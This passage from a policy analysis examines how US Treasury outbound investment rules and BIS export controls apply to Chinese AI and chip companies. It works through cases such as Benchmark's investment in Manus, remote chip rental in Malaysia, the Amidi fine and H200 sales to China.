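Treasury's rule applies to entering the venture, whatever form the American contribution takes. The rule bans the venture if its chips will reach the limits in ECCN 3A090.a, and requires a report if they will be weaker. The same holds if the partners put the venture in Malaysia.

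The American company needs a BIS licence to send the designs to Shanghai if they contain controlled technology, but may be able to send older technology without one. It has to satisfy BIS on the export and the Treasury on the venture, because a licence or exemption from one does not meet the other's requirements.

If the American company simply licensed the same designs to the Chinese company for a fee, it would have only BIS to deal with.

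### An American at a foreign fund

A foreign fund that no American controls can make investments that Treasury bans for Americans. But a US citizen who works there may not "knowingly direct" such a deal. This restriction applies to officers, directors and others with executive authority who use that authority to order, decide on or approve the investment, including by voting for it as one member of an investment committee.

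An accountant at the fund who studies the target's finances on management's instructions does not break the rule, because the accountant has no power to decide. A partner with that power can avoid a violation by staying out of the decision, the deal documents and the negotiations with the target, and the fund can then go ahead with the deal.

The ban on directing covers only prohibited transactions. A US citizen may lead a foreign fund's investment in a Chinese company that makes ordinary chips without reporting it. An American fund making the same investment would have to file a report. Treasury therefore gets less information about American involvement when the fund is foreign.

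The 2026 proposal would restrict Americans at foreign funds more, even if Treasury kept the wording on directing deals unchanged. For example, a Chinese company might have trained a general-purpose AI model with 10²⁴ operations and intend none of the listed uses for it. Today an investment in that company is only notifiable, so an American partner at a foreign fund may direct the deal. Under the flat ban on AI investment that WilmerHale describes, the partner would have to stay out of it.

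Export controls have little effect on this partner in any version, because approving an investment is not an export and BIS's restriction on US persons covers shipping and servicing items for Chinese chipmaking.

### Benchmark and Manus

In 2025, Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, invested in Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that moved to Singapore. Manus became known for an AI agent that carries out tasks for users and runs largely on other companies' models.

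How the outbound rule treats Benchmark's investment in Manus depends partly on whether Manus counted as Chinese when the investment closed. A later move to Singapore would not change the answer. A company already based in Singapore could still count as Chinese because of its owners or because its managers ran it mainly from China.

The other question is whether Manus was developing an AI system in Treasury's sense, which depends on whether it substantively modified other companies' models. Treasury gives removing a model's safeguards as an example of a substantive modification. If Manus only built a product around the models, Benchmark could invest without reporting the investment.

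The difference could be large because of how Treasury counts computing power. When a developer combines existing models, Treasury adds up the operations used to train all of them. By the same logic, if a start-up substantively modified a leading model, Treasury would probably count the computing power used to train the original. The start-up could go from outside the rule to above the 10²⁵ threshold for a ban after doing very little training itself. An investor would need to know exactly what engineers had done to the models, and the start-up would hold much of that information.

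The 2026 proposal would make it easier to settle whether a company counts as Chinese, since control or direction by Chinese founders could be enough. Whether a company that builds on other people's models counts as developing AI would remain unsettled unless Treasury also changed how it treats such companies. The proposal would not apply to Benchmark's completed deal.

BIS's rules matter to a company like Manus only when it wants computing power. If it is headquartered in Singapore and has no Chinese parent, it can rent American chips without triggering the remote-access rule, even if Chinese citizens own enough of it for Treasury to treat it as Chinese.

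### A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia

Until November 2026, a Chinese AI company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them abroad. The chips stayed in Malaysia, for example, while the customer in China sent work to them and received the results. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export controls. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

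The remote-access rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau will judge applications case by case. Data centres must also investigate Chinese ownership and control of their customers, although the licence requirement depends on headquarters.

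"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. If the Malaysian operator rents 500 of these chips to Chinese companies, it stays below the limit, but 1,000 chips would total about 15.8 million TPP and require a licence.

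A customer just below the limit, with 760 H100s, can still train smaller models. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would reach 10²³ training operations, Treasury's current threshold for a report, in about four days. They would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵, its current threshold for a ban, so the limit makes it hard to train the largest models at a competitive pace.

Operators can't avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators without any of them crossing the threshold. That would be less useful for training one large model, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly.

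The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes. If the Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies, it needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Operators that were already providing significant computing power to such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, and Wiley's account of the 2009 and 2014 opinions helps explain why.

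BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent more than the threshold for that purpose, but not to train a general AI model.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. They need it even if the data centre will serve no Chinese customers. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this country-based licence, but the limit on serving Chinese companies still applies.

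Treasury's outbound rule does not stop the Chinese company from renting the chips, because a rental contract gives no American a stake in the company. The rule may stop an American fund from financing the company, however. Treasury counts the operations used to train a model wherever the chips are, so training in Malaysia counts toward the threshold for a ban just as training in Shanghai does.

Treasury nevertheless played a large part in writing the BIS rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

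## How the two regimes have worked in practice

### About 100 notifications and one fine

Investors sent the US Treasury Department about 100 notifications in the outbound rule's first 21 months, according to the department's 2026 proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*. All concerned chips or AI. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, and individual investors and entrepreneurs.

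Treasury's figure works out at just under five notifications a month, about the same rate as the 401 Chinese AI deals with American investors that Georgetown's CSET counted for 2015 to 2021. The match is probably a coincidence. Treasury's figure includes chip companies and deals by foreign subsidiaries, and a single funding round can produce several notifications if several Americans join it. It leaves out banned deals and AI deals too minor to report. The notifications do show that Americans still make some of the investments that the rule allows.

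The number of filings with Treasury does not measure how much investment the outbound rule has deterred. A fund files nothing if it decides against investing in a Shanghai chip designer because of the ban, if it has stopped looking at Chinese companies, or if it breaks the rule and hopes Treasury won't notice. A low count could therefore mean strong deterrence, poor compliance or a lack of interest.

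Treasury has announced one penalty under the outbound investment rules, a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the parent of the organisation behind Plug and Play Tech Center (Newsroom America, *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controls invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment was legal, but Amidi did not report it. Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October (Simpson Thacher, *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*, 2026).

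The fine was more than twice the size of the investment. Treasury said it found the deal through regular monitoring of compliance and the market, according to a Taiwanese news report (方, 2026, *美財政部對外投資安全計畫首開罰 業者對中敏感技術投資面臨高額監管*). So Treasury can find a small, unreported deal made through a foreign subsidiary, but one case doesn't show how many it misses. But Rhodium Group notes that Treasury struggled to justify reviewing Benchmark's investment in Manus after Manus had moved to Singapore.

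The 2026 proposal would ban AI investment outright, so a deal like Amidi's, which is above the proposed $50,000 minimum, would probably be illegal even if the investor reported it.

### American money was already leaving

Foreign investors began withdrawing from Chinese start-ups well before the outbound rule. ChinaTalk reports that deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 and roughly 20 percent in 2023. Biden signed his order in August 2023, and the rule took effect almost 17 months later, so neither can explain most of that decline.

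ChinaTalk attributes the decline to rising tension between the two countries. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024) points to the coming investment restrictions and Beijing's funding of its own industries. It also cites American industrial subsidies, which made the United States and countries such as Mexico and Vietnam more attractive.

According to ChinaTalk, many international firms split off their Chinese businesses, shrank them or left China in anticipation of the rule. Comparing investment before and after January 2025 would therefore miss some of the rule's effect.

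The most recent figures come from China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025), which uses data from the research firm Dealroom and puts American investors' share of Chinese technology venture funding at under 2 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Total funding that quarter was $6.9 billion, 45 percent less than a year earlier, so American investors contributed less than about $140 million.

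KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*, which uses a different data provider, reports that Chinese start-ups raised $6.6 billion from abroad in the first eight months of the year, apparently 2025. That was a little over 10 percent of their funding, down from about half in 2018. These figures imply total funding of up to $25 billion a quarter, several times Dealroom's total, so the two providers must be counting different things, and they agree only on the direction.

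Neither set of figures isolates AI and chips. A better test would compare American investment in Chinese AI and chips with American investment in Chinese sectors that the rule does not cover. If the rule had an effect, investment in AI and chips should have fallen faster.

The outbound investment rule may do more to keep American investors from returning to China than it did to drive them out. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) reports that Chinese venture investment remains below its 2021 peak, but that AI takes a growing share of it. American funds would normally be drawn to a boom like that.

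### Chip sales from the H20 to the H200

While Treasury was restricting investment, the Trump administration tightened and then loosened its policy on selling chips to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, even though the chip was outside ECCN 3A090. BIS can impose such a requirement on one company by letter, without changing the control list.

For the next few months, Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China without a licence, but an American fund could invest in a Shanghai company designing an equivalent chip if it reported the deal.

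The administration reversed course in July and said it would grant licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the permitted sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, the same as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 by reviewing applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case.

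As conditions of the sales, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent tester in the United States must check the chips' performance and security, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States on their way to China. When they do, the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. The chips probably take this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

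Sales of the H200 to China started slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these chips had to stay outside mainland China.

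Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

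On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive the week before, returned later that month and still defends licensed sales. By early December, however, Nvidia had not announced new shipments. US policy still allows these sales, but Nvidia is not making them and Beijing limits them. The remote-access rule has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent the same chips abroad.

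### A company that can buy chips but not take investment

ByteDance, one of the approved buyers, is privately owned, so Treasury's exception for publicly traded shares does not apply to it. A developer of its size may well have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and if ByteDance has, Americans cannot make a new venture investment in it.

Training on these chips could take a developer over that threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H200s perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. So the US government can license the sale of the chips to a Chinese company, then bar Americans from investing in that company because of a model it trained on them.

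The mismatch is larger for unlisted chip designers than for listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose shares Americans can still buy on an exchange. An American company may get a licence to sell China a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, but no American may invest in an unlisted Chinese company designing a chip with a TPP of 4,800. This is because BIS changed how it judges licence applications but didn't change the export control entry that Treasury uses to define which chips its investment ban covers.

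The 2026 proposal would widen the gap, because the ban on AI investment would no longer depend on model size. Rhodium Group contrasts the proposal with the "laissez-faire approach to tech controls" in much of Trump's second term.

### The argument for selling chips but not investing

On one view, the two policies are consistent. Chip sales bring money to the United States, and Chinese buyers will need American suppliers again when they want better chips, whereas American investment in Chinese companies sends money to China and may help build rivals.

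Huang makes the first half of this argument. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he warned two House committees that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei a protected home market to expand in. Kessler has also argued that H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters of investment controls make the second half, including Singleton, who told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities.

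The argument is strongest for chip designers, which compete directly with Nvidia. It is weaker for AI developers, because selling chips to ByteDance also helps ByteDance compete with American developers.

Events have weakened the claim about dependence. Beijing restricted H200 imports because it wants to rely less on American technology. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, said in January 2026 that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Huang fears that American restrictions will give Huawei a protected market, but Beijing has protected that market itself, even when Washington allowed sales.

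In May 2025 Huang argued that American restrictions had already strengthened Chinese competitors. The restrictions may well have pushed Beijing towards self-reliance, but if so, it will be hard to restore China's dependence on American chips by offering licences now.

H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. These sales were $2.4 billion in the following quarter, and if the tariff applied to all of them, the government would have collected about $600 million.

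### The argument that chips matter more

Others would restrict chips first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the anger of China hawks who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power.

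Senators from both parties took a similar position when Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

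If Chinese developers have plenty of money but too little computing power, these critics' position implies that the government has put its stricter rule on investment, the smaller risk, although the critics were not themselves comparing chips with capital.

Chinese AI companies seem to find money easier to get than good chips. Scott complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, an inconvenience they would have little reason to accept if they had enough good chips at home. Meanwhile, local governments have replaced foreign investors as they left. According to KrASIA, funds backed by the cities of Beijing and Shanghai own shares in Z.ai, one of China's best-known AI developers, alongside technology companies such as Alibaba.

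Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter was at least 17 times the American venture money that went into Chinese technology start-ups in the first quarter of 2025. This comparison somewhat understates the importance of the outbound rule, because the rule had already deterred some investors. It also leaves out the contacts and advice that come with an investment.

Beijing has not let the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong into mainland China, though it surely would if China were desperate for computing power. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers want the best chips they can get now, while Beijing is willing to keep those chips out for a time so that Chinese chipmakers have customers.

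Chips seem to matter more to AI developers than American capital does. The case for investment controls is stronger for companies that make chips and chipmaking tools, because their success could end the chip shortage. Money is not scarce for these companies either. In Dealroom's figures, 82 percent of venture funding went to manufacturing, especially semiconductors, so the rule is useful there because it cuts off the other help that investors bring. If the rule matters most for chipmakers, the 2026 proposal's priorities look odd, since its biggest change is to ban investment in AI developers of every size.

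### Investors from other countries

Investors from other countries have not replaced Americans on a large scale. If they had, the outbound rule would hurt American funds without doing much to China. Foreign investors' overall share of Chinese start-up funding has fallen, and the replacement money has come mainly from within China. Most of the remaining foreign money is probably not American, judging by figures from KrASIA and Dealroom, though the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

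The rule also reaches some foreign funds indirectly. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes a "pressure chain" that begins with the institutions that invest in funds. A European fund with an American pension fund as an investor may have to promise not to use the pension fund's money for covered deals, and may then decide that investing in Chinese AI is not worth the trouble.

Replacement is a greater concern in biotechnology, which the 2026 proposal would add. According to Rhodium Group, Treasury worries that large American drug companies would lose access to Chinese research while their European competitors kept it. The proposal would also require American executives at foreign companies to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. Treasury would learn more about such deals, but the foreign companies could still make them.

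Allied governments have mostly been slower to act. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU countries to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, but did not ask them to ban any. Taiwan, an exception, has long required government approval for investment in mainland China. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use the economic security terms in recent trade deals to press its trading partners to align their investment and export rules with its own.

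### Beijing's response

The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* describes a reported plan by Beijing to require leading Chinese AI companies to get government approval before accepting American money.

An approval system like this would let Beijing admit American investors whose contacts and advice it wants and refuse those it suspects of taking technology or influence out of the country. The plan therefore does not necessarily show that Beijing places little value on American investors.

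Beijing also blocked the sale of Manus to Meta in 2026. Morgan Lewis explains that China can still pressure companies that move abroad if they keep employees, data or customers in China.

These measures could strain the US-China truce, which Trump and Xi Jinping have extended into January 2027. Treasury's final rule is due in March 2027.
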